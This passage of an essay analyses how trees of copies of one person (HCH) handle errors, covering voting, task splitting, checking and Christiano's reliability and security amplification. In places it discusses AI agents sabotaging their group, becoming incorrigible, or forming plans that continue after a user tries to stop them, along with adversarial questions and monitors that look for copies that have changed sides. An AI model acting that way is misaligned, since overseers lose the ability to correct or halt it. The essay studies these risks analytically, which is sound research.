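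The 91% for eleven independent people also depends on the assumption that the problems one person finds hard are unrelated to the problems the others find hard. If half of each person's hard problems are hard for everyone and the rest fall at random, eleven people reach about 83%, and no number of people can get past 85%. If everyone finds the same problems hard and has Hugh's accuracies, the panel of different people does exactly as badly as the panel of copies.

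When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that a large panel of samples from one model converges on the model's most frequent answer to each question. A large panel can therefore correct slips. If Hugh gets a long multiplication right 40% of the time and his errors scatter over dozens of different totals, a big enough panel of Hughs will almost always get it right. Voting doesn't help with the bat-and-ball problem, because most wrong answers to it are 10 cents.

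### Why ρ isn't enough

In the 69% example, the spread between 90% and 20% gives ρ ≈ 0.48, so the effective number of votes can't exceed about 2.1. As you add copies, the effective number rises from 1.5 for three to 1.9 for eleven, but the majority's accuracy falls. This can happen because the effective number measures how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, while the majority's accuracy depends on how often that share ends up below half.

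A second person is right about 84% of the time on 82% of problems and never right on the other 18%. This person has the same overall accuracy as Hugh, 69%, and the same ρ, 0.48. Yet eleven copies of this person have a correct majority about 82% of the time, compared with 70% for eleven Hughs, because the second person has fewer hard problems and voting can fix all the errors on the rest.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* makes the general point that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine how often a majority is right. They fix how often two voters are right together, but for a majority of three you also need to know how often all three are. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, fills the gap by assuming that difficulty varies smoothly from question to question, following what statisticians call a beta distribution. For three voters that gives

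M = p × [p + ρ(1 − p)] × [3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)] ÷ (1 + ρ)

As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the majority's predicted accuracy falls from Condorcet's value to the accuracy of a single voter. At p = 0.69 and ρ = 0.48, the predicted accuracy is 70.5%, but three copies of Hugh reach 71.2% and three copies of the second person reach 76.5%. Kaniovski found a family of cases in which correlation does not change the majority's accuracy.

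ρ also depends on which questions you ask. If you gave Hugh only the hard problems in the example, he would have the same 20% chance on each, so his copies' errors would be uncorrelated. They would count as fully independent voters, and voting would take them from 20% to nearly zero. A low measured ρ is therefore reassuring only if you also know that the person is usually right on that kind of question.

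### Diversity against ability

Independence can make up for quite a lot of ability. Eleven independent people who are each right only 58% of the time have a correct majority about 71% of the time, slightly better than eleven Hughs who are each right 69% of the time. But adding weaker members to a panel can make it less accurate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, so trading ability for independence doesn't always improve the result.

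Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, solvers search for the best solution instead of voting. Each possible solution has a value, and only one has the highest. A solver starts from some solution, improves it as far as they can and stops. In a group, the next solver continues from there, and the group finishes when nobody can improve the solution further.

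The theorem has four main conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the population can change it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group drawn from a large enough population will outperform an equally large group of that population's best individual solvers.

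In a small example, a problem has four solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100. Ann can turn the 40 or the 60 into the 80 but then gets stuck. Bob can turn the 80 into the 100 but can't improve the 40 or the 60. If all four starting points are equally likely, Ann averages 85 and Bob averages 75. Ten copies of Ann still average 85, because they all get stuck in the same place. Ann and Bob together always reach 100.

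The theorem itself produces groups like the ten Anns. It draws solvers with repetition from a limited number of types, so in a large enough population the "best" group consists entirely of copies of the single best solver. The mathematician Abigail Thompson made this one of her main objections in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She also showed that the theorem was false as stated, because two solvers could alternate forever between two solutions of equal value. She argued that the theorem is trivial once such ties are ruled out, because if one solver sometimes gets stuck and somebody can always help, a group that includes everybody will beat any number of copies of that solver.

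Hong and Page had also run simulations, in which the best solvers were different individuals. Random groups still did slightly better than groups of the best solvers. Thompson attributed this to the benefits of randomness in searching, which computer scientists have long used, and denied that it showed anything about diversity.

Defenders such as Daniel Kuehn replied that the gap in the theorem is easy to repair and that a simple proof doesn't make a result useless. Daniel Singer argued in 2019, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, that diversity does explain the simulations. The original simulations used problems in which the values of neighbouring solutions were unrelated, so skill on one problem did little to predict skill on the next. Also in 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues simulated smoother problems, where skill carried over, and found that groups of the best solvers could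 outperform the others.

Thompson seems right that the theorem is a poor argument for replacing experts with a random crowd, since its "experts" are clones. But HCH is made of clones, so the comparison is relevant there, and the trivial version of the theorem still holds. If Hugh gets stuck because of a blind spot rather than a slip, passing the problem to another Hugh doesn't help.

The theorem also assumes that everyone can tell a better solution from a worse one. When Bob turns the 80 into the 100, Ann sees at once that his solution is better. The assumption is reasonable for a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, but much less so for a question like which transit system a city should build. There, Hugh may reject a good suggestion because of the same blind spot that kept him from thinking of it.

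### What the theorems take as given

All of these results require ρ, or the spread of difficulty behind it, which we can estimate only from questions with known answers. Zhang measured a ρ of 0.96 among three language models making daily stock recommendations, but that figure may be a poor guide to other models and questions, and especially to people.

The theorems also assume that everybody works on the same problem, whether they vote, average their estimates or take turns. The copies in the dinner tree work on different problems, and correlation can help in such a tree. If a final answer needs two sub-answers that are each right 69% of the time, both are right 48% of the time when the errors are independent, and 69% of the time when the two copies always succeed or fail together.

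## How slips and blind spots travel through a tree of copies

In a tree of copies, Hugh does several jobs. One copy splits the question, others answer the parts, and the first copy combines their answers. Other copies may vote on an answer or check it. The harm from a blind spot differs from job to job, and in some jobs a team of copies is no worse than a team of different people.

### Splitting the question

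In the dinner tree, the top copy asked how late the flight would land and how long the trip into town would take. Suppose Hugh also has to leave his suitcase at a hotel, which takes half an hour, and he never thinks of this when he plans an evening. Copies A and B both answer correctly, the top copy adds correctly and gets 6:35, and Hugh arrives at 7:05. No copy lower down could have caught the mistake, because neither question involves the hotel, and putting each question to a hundred copies wouldn't help.

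AI agents make this kind of mistake too. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies how agents fail at long tasks, describes agents that understand the overall goal but split it into wrong, incomplete or badly ordered steps. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and the agent has fewer ways to recover as the task goes on.

Different people can be especially useful here because they can pool their lists of subquestions, and a missing question only has to occur to one of them. Suppose each person overlooks some necessary subquestion 10% of the time. Three people whose oversights are independent will all miss it in 1 case out of 1,000. If Hugh's oversights are all blind spots, three copies of him will all miss it in 100 cases out of 1,000, just as he would alone. Whoever merges the lists still has to see why the extra question matters, but that is usually easier than thinking of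 it. Hugh would immediately see why "Where will you leave your suitcase?" matters.

### Answering the parts

Suppose the final answer needs ten sub-answers to be right, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of trees contain at least one wrong sub-answer. If all ten sub-answers are always wrong together, only 1% of trees contain an error. Correlated errors help more as the number of sub-answers that must be right grows.

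*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general limits when every part has to be right. At best, the whole is as reliable as its least reliable part. At worst, its failure rate is the sum of the parts' failure rates, which happens when no two errors coincide. The tree's failure rate in this example must therefore be between 1% and 10%. The range is wider when the steps are less reliable. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the example of ten independent steps with a 95% success rate, which all succeed only about 60% of the time. If the steps always failed together, all ten would succeed 95% of the time.

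Copies of Hugh would get this benefit only if a single blind spot affected many of the parts. If all ten subquestions are about travel times, forgetting the luggage could make all ten answers wrong. But if one is about luggage and another is about Portuguese tax law, a blind spot about the first won't affect answers to the second, and ten copies will fail about as independently as ten strangers. So when work is divided up, copies are usually about as reliable as equally able strangers, and sometimes more reliable.

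Correlation concentrates the errors in fewer trees without changing the average number of wrong parts, which is 0.1 per tree either way. This helps if one wrong part ruins the answer, but not if a partly correct answer would still be useful.

Shared errors also do more damage when the top copy adds the parts together. Suppose ten copies each estimate how long one stage of a project will take, with a typical error of 5 days. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a typical error of about 16 days. If all ten copies err by the same amount in the same direction, its typical error is 50 days.

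### Combining the answers

In the dinner tree, copy A added 10 minutes of delay for the weather to 25 minutes for congestion. But bad weather often causes congestion, so A may have counted some of the same minutes twice. Neither of the copies below could warn him, because neither saw the other's answer. If Hugh tends to overlook this sort of overlap, a second copy in A's place would add the numbers the same way.

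Evidence can overlap in the same way as delays. If three branches of a tree each conclude that the roof is to blame for a damp wall, the copy above them has to decide whether he has three pieces of evidence or one piece repeated three times. The homeowner had the same problem with her three experts, but the copy is probably in a worse position because he sees only the branches' answers and shares any mistaken assumption behind them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which discusses using AI systems to do alignment research, lists combining correlated evidence as an unsolved problem for methods that split up tasks.

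Adding layers doesn't remove shared errors. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models trees in which each agent averages the estimates it receives and passes the result up. For simplicity, it assumes that the correlation between neighbours' errors is the same at every level. Under that assumption, and if messages arrive intact, the error keeps shrinking as the tree gets deeper.

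Assuming a constant ρ is too optimistic for copies of one person, because they share blind spots across the whole tree. Suppose 81 copies estimate the same number, with ρ = 0.5 between any two of them, and the tree averages their estimates in groups of three, four times over. Each layer reduces the error from slips but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.9, then 0.96. The final answer has 51% of the error variance of a single copy, whereas a constant ρ would have predicted 20%. A copy near the top will therefore see reports that agree almost perfectly, but he would be wrong to find this reassuring, because the reports still contain the same shared error.

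### Reliability amplification

Splitting a question into ten parts can make failure ten times as likely, so Christiano wanted a second procedure that would bring the failure rate back down. He called it reliability amplification and described it in 2016. He was worried about more than wrong answers, since an AI agent that fails might work against the people it is supposed to help. In his simple model, an agent drawn at random is bad with probability ε and otherwise good. The procedure for a single decision is as follows:

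1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while, and then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Take the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

If all three agents are good, so is the result. If two or more are bad, the group will probably fail, but the chance of that is only about 3ε². The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be ε. If the two good agents can always recognise each other's proposals as good, the overall failure rate falls to about 3ε².

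With ε = 1%, that best case cuts the failure rate to 0.03%. If the good agents do somewhat better than chance, so that the bad proposal wins one time in six, the failure rate is about 0.5%. Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure could turn even a small advantage into a large improvement.

In the best case, voting removes more error than splitting adds. A tree that needs ten answers, with three agents voting on each, fails about 10 × 3ε² = 30ε² of the time. That is less than ε when ε is below about 3%, so below that level each further round of splitting and voting makes the system more reliable. But voting leaves agents less time to think about the question, because they spend some of it arguing. Christiano considered it "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" that the two procedures together would increase both capability and reliability.

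The scheme needs good agents to recognise good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If agents who pick good answers can't recognise the other good answers, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A bad agent that is much smarter than the other two might talk them into its own proposal. Even if it can't, it may be able to steer them towards one of their own proposals that has a flaw too subtle for them to see.

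A series of decisions is harder still. If each agent has its own long-term plan, choosing one agent's first move commits the group to that agent, and the others can't take over if it later fails. The agents need a shared plan that any of them could continue.

Copies of Hugh meet these conditions unusually well. They are equally able and would find each other's plans easy to follow. They would recognise a good answer because it is the kind they give themselves, but this would also lead them to approve many bad answers.

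A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it assumes a small chance of failure on *every* input. Voting makes an agent fail more often on questions it usually gets wrong, as it did with Hugh's hard problems. The reader then realised that Christiano had set this problem aside under the name "security amplification". Another reader doubted that combining three identical agents could be useful at all. Christiano confirmed that an agent only counts as good in his model if it is good on all inputs.

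He later made the same point about himself. A clever argument might persuade a copy of Christiano to sabotage the group's work, and showing ten copies the same argument wouldn't help, because "we'll just have ten copies all of whom are behaving incorrigibly", meaning that they have stopped cooperating with the people they work for. So reliability amplification is a remedy for slips and was never meant to deal with blind spots.

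### How much a vote helps

Suppose Hugh has a blind spot on 2% of questions, where he is always wrong, and slips on 1% of the rest. Alone, he is wrong on 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98% of questions. When three copies vote, a slip affects the result only if two of them slip on the same question, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The blind spot remains, so the error rate is 2.03%.

| Who answers | Error rate |
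|---|---|
| One copy of Hugh | 2.98% |
| Majority of three copies | 2.03% |
| Majority of eleven copies | 2.00% |
| Majority of three people who share half of their blind spots | 1.12% |
| Majority of three people with independent blind spots | 0.26% |

The people in the last two rows are individually no better than Hugh. If their blind spots are independent, three of them are nearly eight times as reliable as three copies of Hugh. If half of each person's blind spots are shared by everyone, most of that advantage disappears.

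Suppose a tree needs ten sub-answers on unrelated subjects. If one copy of Hugh answers each, at least one answer is wrong in 26% of trees, and ten different people with the same error rate would do no better. If three copies vote on every sub-answer, the failure rate drops to 18.5%. If three people with independent blind spots vote on each, it drops to 2.6%. Using copies is therefore no disadvantage when the work is only divided up, but it loses most of the benefit of having several people answer the same question.

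Two experiments with language models show both sides of this. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had copies of one small model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each copy was given the current position and a general strategy, and chose a single move. Copies kept voting until one move was three votes ahead. The system made no errors.

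The calculation behind this is simple. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. The method works as long as no wrong move is more likely than the right one. Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, some steps were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

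In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the same approach to a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 on each side, which takes just 168 moves, voting raised it only from 0% to 16%, and extra votes didn't help because the copies kept agreeing on the same wrong move.

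Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so another model could have helped. Pushkin and Abbé also got o4-mini past some of its hard steps by having it plan eight moves ahead from several nearby positions, which raised its success rate with 12 pieces a side to 56%.

In both experiments the models received the strategy in advance, so these results don't show how well copies split up a problem. Meyerson and colleagues did try letting agents propose ways to split large multiplications and vote on the proposals. The early results were promising, but a vote can only choose among the splits that agents propose.

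The 2% in Hugh's example depends on which questions he gets. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a tree whose lowest questions go to a human. Repeating a question deals with random errors, but systematic errors require different questions. The post suggests assuming that the human is wrong on at most some small fraction of questions, without knowing which ones. But it points out that somebody who is wrong about 2% of the questions people normally ask may be wrong about a far larger share of the strange questions that come up in a tree, especially when AI systems choose them.

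### Checking the answers

If Hugh always forgets the luggage, an estimate that leaves it out will look complete to a copy of him who checks it. This limits the benefit of having a copy check an answer instead of answering the question again, even though noticing a mistake is often easier than avoiding it.

Aksu shows that a check works like Goldman's second expert, with each acceptance multiplying the odds that the answer is right. If the checks are conditionally independent, the failure rate falls exponentially with their number.

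Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when some errors are more convincing than others. The errors that pass the early checks are the more convincing ones, so each later check catches a smaller share of those that remain. In one example, half of the initial answers are right. The checker accepts all of these and catches 70% of the wrong ones on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.2% if the checks were independent. After ten checks, the figures are 1.8% and 0.0006%.

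No number of checks can bring the failure rate to zero if the checker never catches some errors. Suppose copies of Hugh catch every slip, reject no right answers and miss every error that comes from a blind spot. Unlimited checking then leaves an error rate of 0.02 ÷ (0.9702 + 0.02) = 2.02%, almost the same as voting. A single check by an equally able person with independent blind spots leaves about 0.09%, if that person misses errors only on questions they would have got wrong themselves.

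*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether checkers miss the errors they would have made themselves, using six AI models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how hard each model's errors were to spot, models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

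Han cites a slightly more hopeful 2025 study by Ken Tsui, in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from outside. A separate copy might therefore do better than an author rereading their own work. The medical results suggest that it would still do worse than a different model, because the models in those tests accepted their own errors too readily even though the errors weren't labeled with their source.

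Checkers can also do harm by "correcting" things that were right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* gives a condition for checking to be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a step is right, c the chance that the checker flags an error, and r the chance that a flagged error gets fixed. Let f be the chance that the checker flags a correct step, and b the chance that the resulting change spoils it. Checking helps if

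(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

A shared blind spot lowers c, so a copy can raise fewer false alarms before its checking does more harm than good. Suppose a checker fixes every error they notice, but also flags 3% of Hugh's correct answers and makes half of those wrong. If the checker is another Hugh, who notices only slips, the error rate rises from 2.98% to about 3.5%, while an outsider who notices 97% of errors lowers it to about 1.5%.

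Having the checkers vote doesn't solve the problem. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that repeating a check makes the verdict more consistent without changing which answers the checker tends to accept. In simulations, *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) compared one verdict with a majority of five, with the error rate of a single verdict held constant. Five independent verdicts raised accuracy from 66% to 77%. When many of the errors came from a shared prompt, accuracy reached only 71%, and when the errors were deliberately aligned, it fell to 65%.

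Identical checkers can still be very useful in the right conditions. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) analyse a system in which one model generates an answer and several identical checkers vote on it. If too few approve, the generator tries again. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer after GPT-4o-mini had solved a maths problem, and the model then gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. Requiring approval from four of six checkers cut this to 15.6%, at about 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In the other test, an older model revealed a secret password 22% of the time, and checking cut this to 3.2%.

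Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can be made as low as you like if the answer that checkers approve most often is a good one. This condition is easier to meet than the one for voting, because the good answer doesn't have to be the one the generator gives most often. In the maths test, the checkers saw only the problem and the proposed answer, so the user's insistence couldn't sway them, whereas Christiano's ten copies all hear the misleading argument.

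The condition fails for a blind spot like the bat-and-ball problem. Suppose Hugh answers 10 cents 80% of the time and 5 cents otherwise, and when checking, he approves 10 cents 90% of the time and 5 cents 40% of the time. If five copies must all approve an answer, they accept 59% of the wrong answers but only 1% of the right ones, which raises the share of wrong answers from 80% before checking to 99.6% after. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee their condition holds when the number of possible answers is very large, as it is for almost any question worth giving to a tree.

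## Whether splitting a question can remove a shared blind spot

Voting and checking leave Hugh's blind spots in place, but splitting gives the copies different questions. Hugh says that the ball costs 10 cents when he hears the whole bat-and-ball problem, but he can easily answer each of these:

- If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, what does the bat cost?
- What do the two cost together?
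- Is that $1.10?

Three copies taking these questions in turn would discover that 10 cents is wrong, while a hundred copies voting on the original problem would not. This is the best case for copies, because when Hugh fails on a whole question but can answer every part of it, he doesn't need anyone who thinks differently.

Splitting a question helps only if Hugh is much less likely to have a blind spot on each part than on the whole question. Suppose he has a blind spot on 2% of questions, and a tree splits one question into ten parts on unrelated subjects. If he also has a blind spot on 2% of the parts, at least one part goes wrong in about 18% of trees. The tree beats asking Hugh directly only if his blind spots affect fewer than about 0.2% of the parts. Is there any reason to expect blind spots to be that much rarer on simple questions?

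### Christiano's argument

Christiano was mainly worried about what he calls attacks, inputs that reliably make a person behave badly, such as the argument for sabotage that would persuade all ten of his copies. Security amplification is supposed to produce a group that is harder to attack than any of its members, and the argument for it goes like this:

1. Give every question a complexity, k.
2. Suppose that copies can split any complex question into simpler ones, until they reach foundational questions, of complexity k₀, which are too simple to split.
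3. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and suppose that kₐ is greater than k₀.
4. When the group receives a question of complexity kₐ or more, the copies split it into pieces below kₐ. No copy ever reads anything complex enough to be an attack.
5. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Now build a group whose members are themselves groups, and repeat until attacks are too complex for anyone to find.

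In an ordinary tree, the top copy reads the whole question before splitting it, so an attack could work on him. To avoid this, Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which each copy receives a short message containing pointers to other messages. He can open a pointer, start a new copy, send a question to a copy or write a reply, and no copy sees the whole input.

Christiano imagined an agent that fails badly whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy would see the word "playing" and answer questions about it, and another would do the same for "solitaire". Copies above them would handle descriptions such as "the claim that X doesn't have property Y". Together, the copies might understand the sentence without any of them reading it. An attacker would have to get some copy to produce the phrase, and copies could make that unlikely by choosing their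 words partly at random. Christiano conceded that the method probably couldn't help if the fatal phrase were as common as "one more".

He measures complexity by how unlikely a question is to come up. Imagine that he picks questions at random, using various strategies. Half the time, he picks a random question and then takes a random subquestion that arises in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with question Q, its complexity is

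k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, each extra bit of complexity means that the question is half as likely. If every question has N subquestions, then a subquestion Q′ has probability

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] ÷ 2N

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′. When N is 16, the divisor is 32. If 1,000 equally likely questions lead to Q′, then Q′ is at least 31 times as likely as any one of them, and so about 5 bits simpler. But if only one question leads to it, the formula allows Q′ to be 5 bits *more* complex. A subquestion is therefore certain to be simpler only if it doesn't give away the question behind it. For example, a copy who has to say when some event happened can't tell whether the original question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

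Christiano was open about how much of this he hadn't established:

| What the argument requires | Where Christiano left it |
|---|---|
| A procedure for splitting questions | He proposed meta-execution, but said it was an open question whether it could work at all. In a later note he wrote that it clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. |
| A measure of complexity | He proposed the one above and said that it couldn't be the right one. |
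| Every question above the foundational level splits into strictly simpler ones | Unproven. He gave the rough calculation above, and accepted that some human abilities don't split. |
| Every foundational question is safe | Unproven. He thought people could test it. |
| The group behaves well if every member does | Unproven. He called it an important open question. |

To test whether simple questions are safe, people could generate huge numbers of them and look for attacks. Christiano estimated that ten people could produce about two million random questions a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers the first attacks would appear.

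He worries that the group can combine harmless steps into a harmful plan. One copy works out what the user wants, and another works out what behaviour would best achieve it. Neither copy has done anything wrong, but the resulting plan might involve continuing even if the user tried to stop it.

The argument is weaker for ordinary blind spots than for attacks. Short everyday questions plausibly never turn people against their colleagues, but people often get them wrong. Hugh may also fail to split the questions that most need it. In an ordinary tree he splits only the questions he thinks he cannot answer, and the bat-and-ball problem feels easy. Meta-execution would make him split it anyway, but it would not correct any mistaken belief he holds about a foundational question.

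### The price of splitting everything

Some skills only work on whole questions. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, gave the example of translation. A fluent translator has learned from thousands of sentences and can translate a new one, but can't explain most of how they do it. If no copy of the translator sees more than a few words, none of them can use that skill.

Christiano proposed to split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, the copies might not know French at all and could only recommend an English-to-French dictionary. Splitting in effect replaces the original person with a limited one who can respond only to the billion most common questions. Christiano hoped the group could recover what it had lost by learning from the outside world, including human experts.

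He also sketched how copies might work out what a sentence means. For every place the sentence could be cut in two, they ask what each half might mean, and then which pairs of meanings make sense together. Christiano applied this to a sentence Dai had suggested, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. It has 20 words, so there are 19 places to make the first cut, and the copies then have to repeat the process on each half.

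This method depends on explicit knowledge of how language works. Dai asked what would happen if the person misunderstood a word, or if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about something. Splitting could then create a blind spot. Suppose Hugh translates sarcasm well by ear but has a bad theory of how it works. He would translate a whole sarcastic remark correctly, but every copy would get it wrong if the job were split into steps that rely on his theory.

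William Saunders, another researcher who worked on these ideas, agreed that running the copies again with some randomness wouldn't fix an error like that. He suggested tracing a bad translation back through the tree to the step that caused it. Dai doubted that this would work in an enormous tree, where a wrong choice between two meanings might depend on thousands of small judgments. Tracing also requires someone outside the tree to notice that the translation was bad.

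Dai thought the loss went well beyond translation. A good assistant draws on a lifetime's experience of people to guess what someone making a request means and what they would object to. Copies who see only fragments can't use most of that experience, so Dai expected them to take requests too literally without realising it.

### Whether enough limited copies can reach any conclusion

The proposal therefore relies on universality, the hope that enough copies of even a very limited person can reach any conclusion if they are organised in the right way. If that is true, you could write the person's answers to all the foundational questions in a giant table and get arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning from enough lookups.

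Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that splitting a question could remove a shared blind spot. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he imagined people who live for one day, know only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He could see only one way for any number of them to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that takes calculus to understand. They would have to carry out the steps of some program without knowing what it did, and he argued that their good intentions then wouldn't carry over to the result. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols he can't read and so has no control over what the room's messages mean.

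If a question is split into steps so small that Hugh's blind spots can't affect them, his good judgment probably can't affect them much either. The tree might avoid his blind spots, but its answer would be hard to call Hugh's considered judgment, which HCH was meant to produce.

Yudkowsky's other example is a neural network that plays Go and improves somewhat when it runs for longer. You could train a second network to choose immediately the moves that the first chooses after a longer run, then run the second for longer, and so on. If the original network's play would eventually stop improving, repeating this process won't get past that point, because the training uses no outside information about which moves are better. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, didn't have this problem because the rules of Go determine who won.

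Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers even if each had little time. That seems reasonable for blind spots that more thought would fix. For other blind spots, a tree of Hughs is in the same position as the Go network, because Hugh is the only judge of whether he is improving.

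Another challenge to universality concerns Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for results that seemed to come to him in flashes of insight. Other mathematicians have since verified most of these results step by step, so small explicit steps are evidently enough to check them. Defenders of universality still have to explain why such steps should also be enough to find them, when nobody since has reasoned as he did.

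One reply is that the flashes are partly a myth. In a well-known story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, in which the numbers before house x have the same sum as the numbers after it. He knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction. But the condition is equivalent to x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see this within a minute. One solution is house 204 on a street of 288. Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believed that Ramanujan had worked them all out.

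This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it only partly answers the challenge. If his speed came from years of practice with continued fractions, a copy who works for one day can't acquire it, and the tree has to do explicitly what he did by habit, which could take a lot of computation. Christiano hoped that a tree could understand any method of reasoning with only slightly more computation than the method itself uses, but a commenter pointed out that working out *why* an opaque method succeeds might take far more effort than running it.

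Christiano's later, more formal definition of universality compares a group of copies with any other computation that forms beliefs. The group counts as better if an observer who knew both sets of answers would always adopt the group's, so the result depends on the observer. For example, Christiano wrote that a procedure with Alice as the judge can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. He also noted that limiting what each person sees discards some of their knowledge, so the group can't be universal from the point of view of the same person without those limits.

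Hugh is therefore a poor observer of his own copies. If he and they share a blind spot, he will trust their answer for the same reason they gave it, so a tree could look universal to him and still make the same mistakes he does.

### Patterns that spread through the tree

Even if every foundational question is harmless, a tree could still go wrong because of what the copies pass to each other. Charlie Steiner borrowed the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems to describe this. In HCH, an attractor is a set of messages such that a person who reads one tends to write another from the same set. Very sad text might be an attractor, if reading it makes people write more of it.

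Lasting attractors also repair themselves. When a message drifts from the pattern, the next person's reply brings it back. Steiner therefore expected attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, not like flashing lights that brainwash whoever sees them, since a small copying error would destroy the lights' effect.

One commenter answered that if a tree of copies is bound to drift into some strange pattern, then so is our own research. Steiner accepted part of this but pointed out that HCH is a psychological "monoculture" and that its members communicate through very narrow channels. He thought the monoculture would make attractors bigger, stranger and longer-lasting. For example, if Hugh passes on a gloomy tone 99% of the time, the tone survives ten levels of the tree 90% of the time. If the ten levels are different people, who pass it on 70% of the time on average,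 the tone survives only 3% of the time.

Steiner was especially pessimistic about philosophical questions. If Hugh is in an unproductive frame of mind when someone copies him, every copy starts in it. He might know this and ask his copies to search for arguments that could change his mind, but Steiner expected them to return mostly attractors. The quality of the answer would then depend heavily on luck.

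David Udell, then a philosophy PhD student, considered a more dramatic danger, which he calls an adversarial question. This is a question that changes a person's goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. It could contain a persuasive ideological argument or a credible threat. In one of his examples, a copy runs a theorem prover that returns a valid proof that, unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of him and torture them forever.

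Udell thought that a combination of precautions could make the problem manageable:

- A rulebook would forbid the riskiest kinds of search and let copies decline dangerous questions.
- Very short messages would keep adversarial questions from spreading. By Udell's account, Christiano thought that only messages of about six common words were sure to be safe.
- Extra copies would read the others' work and look for signs that someone had changed sides, which would roughly double the cost.

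The last precaution may fail because an argument that persuaded one copy of Hugh may well persuade the copy who reads the transcript.

Udell's readers questioned the other two. A short message doesn't have to convert its recipient by itself, only make them curious enough to ask for more. And if the rulebook has copies decline political questions, the tree can't help with political problems. Udell accepted this, and said that politics could wait for later and better systems. Readers also worried that a hostile AI outside the tree could design an innocent-looking message that caused trouble deep inside it. Udell replied that he had assumed no such adversaries had access to the tree.

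Steiner told Udell that adversarial questions were a somewhat misleading model. They are nearly impossible to eliminate but probably won't turn up unless someone is searching for them, whereas human nature leads people into attractors without any help. Udell came to agree, provided that the tree doesn't create adversaries of its own. Steiner's view also fits ordinary blind spots better, since Hugh can forget the luggage without anyone tricking him.

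### Who designs the splitting

Saunders argued that people often trust HCH for the wrong reason. He described three ways to picture it:

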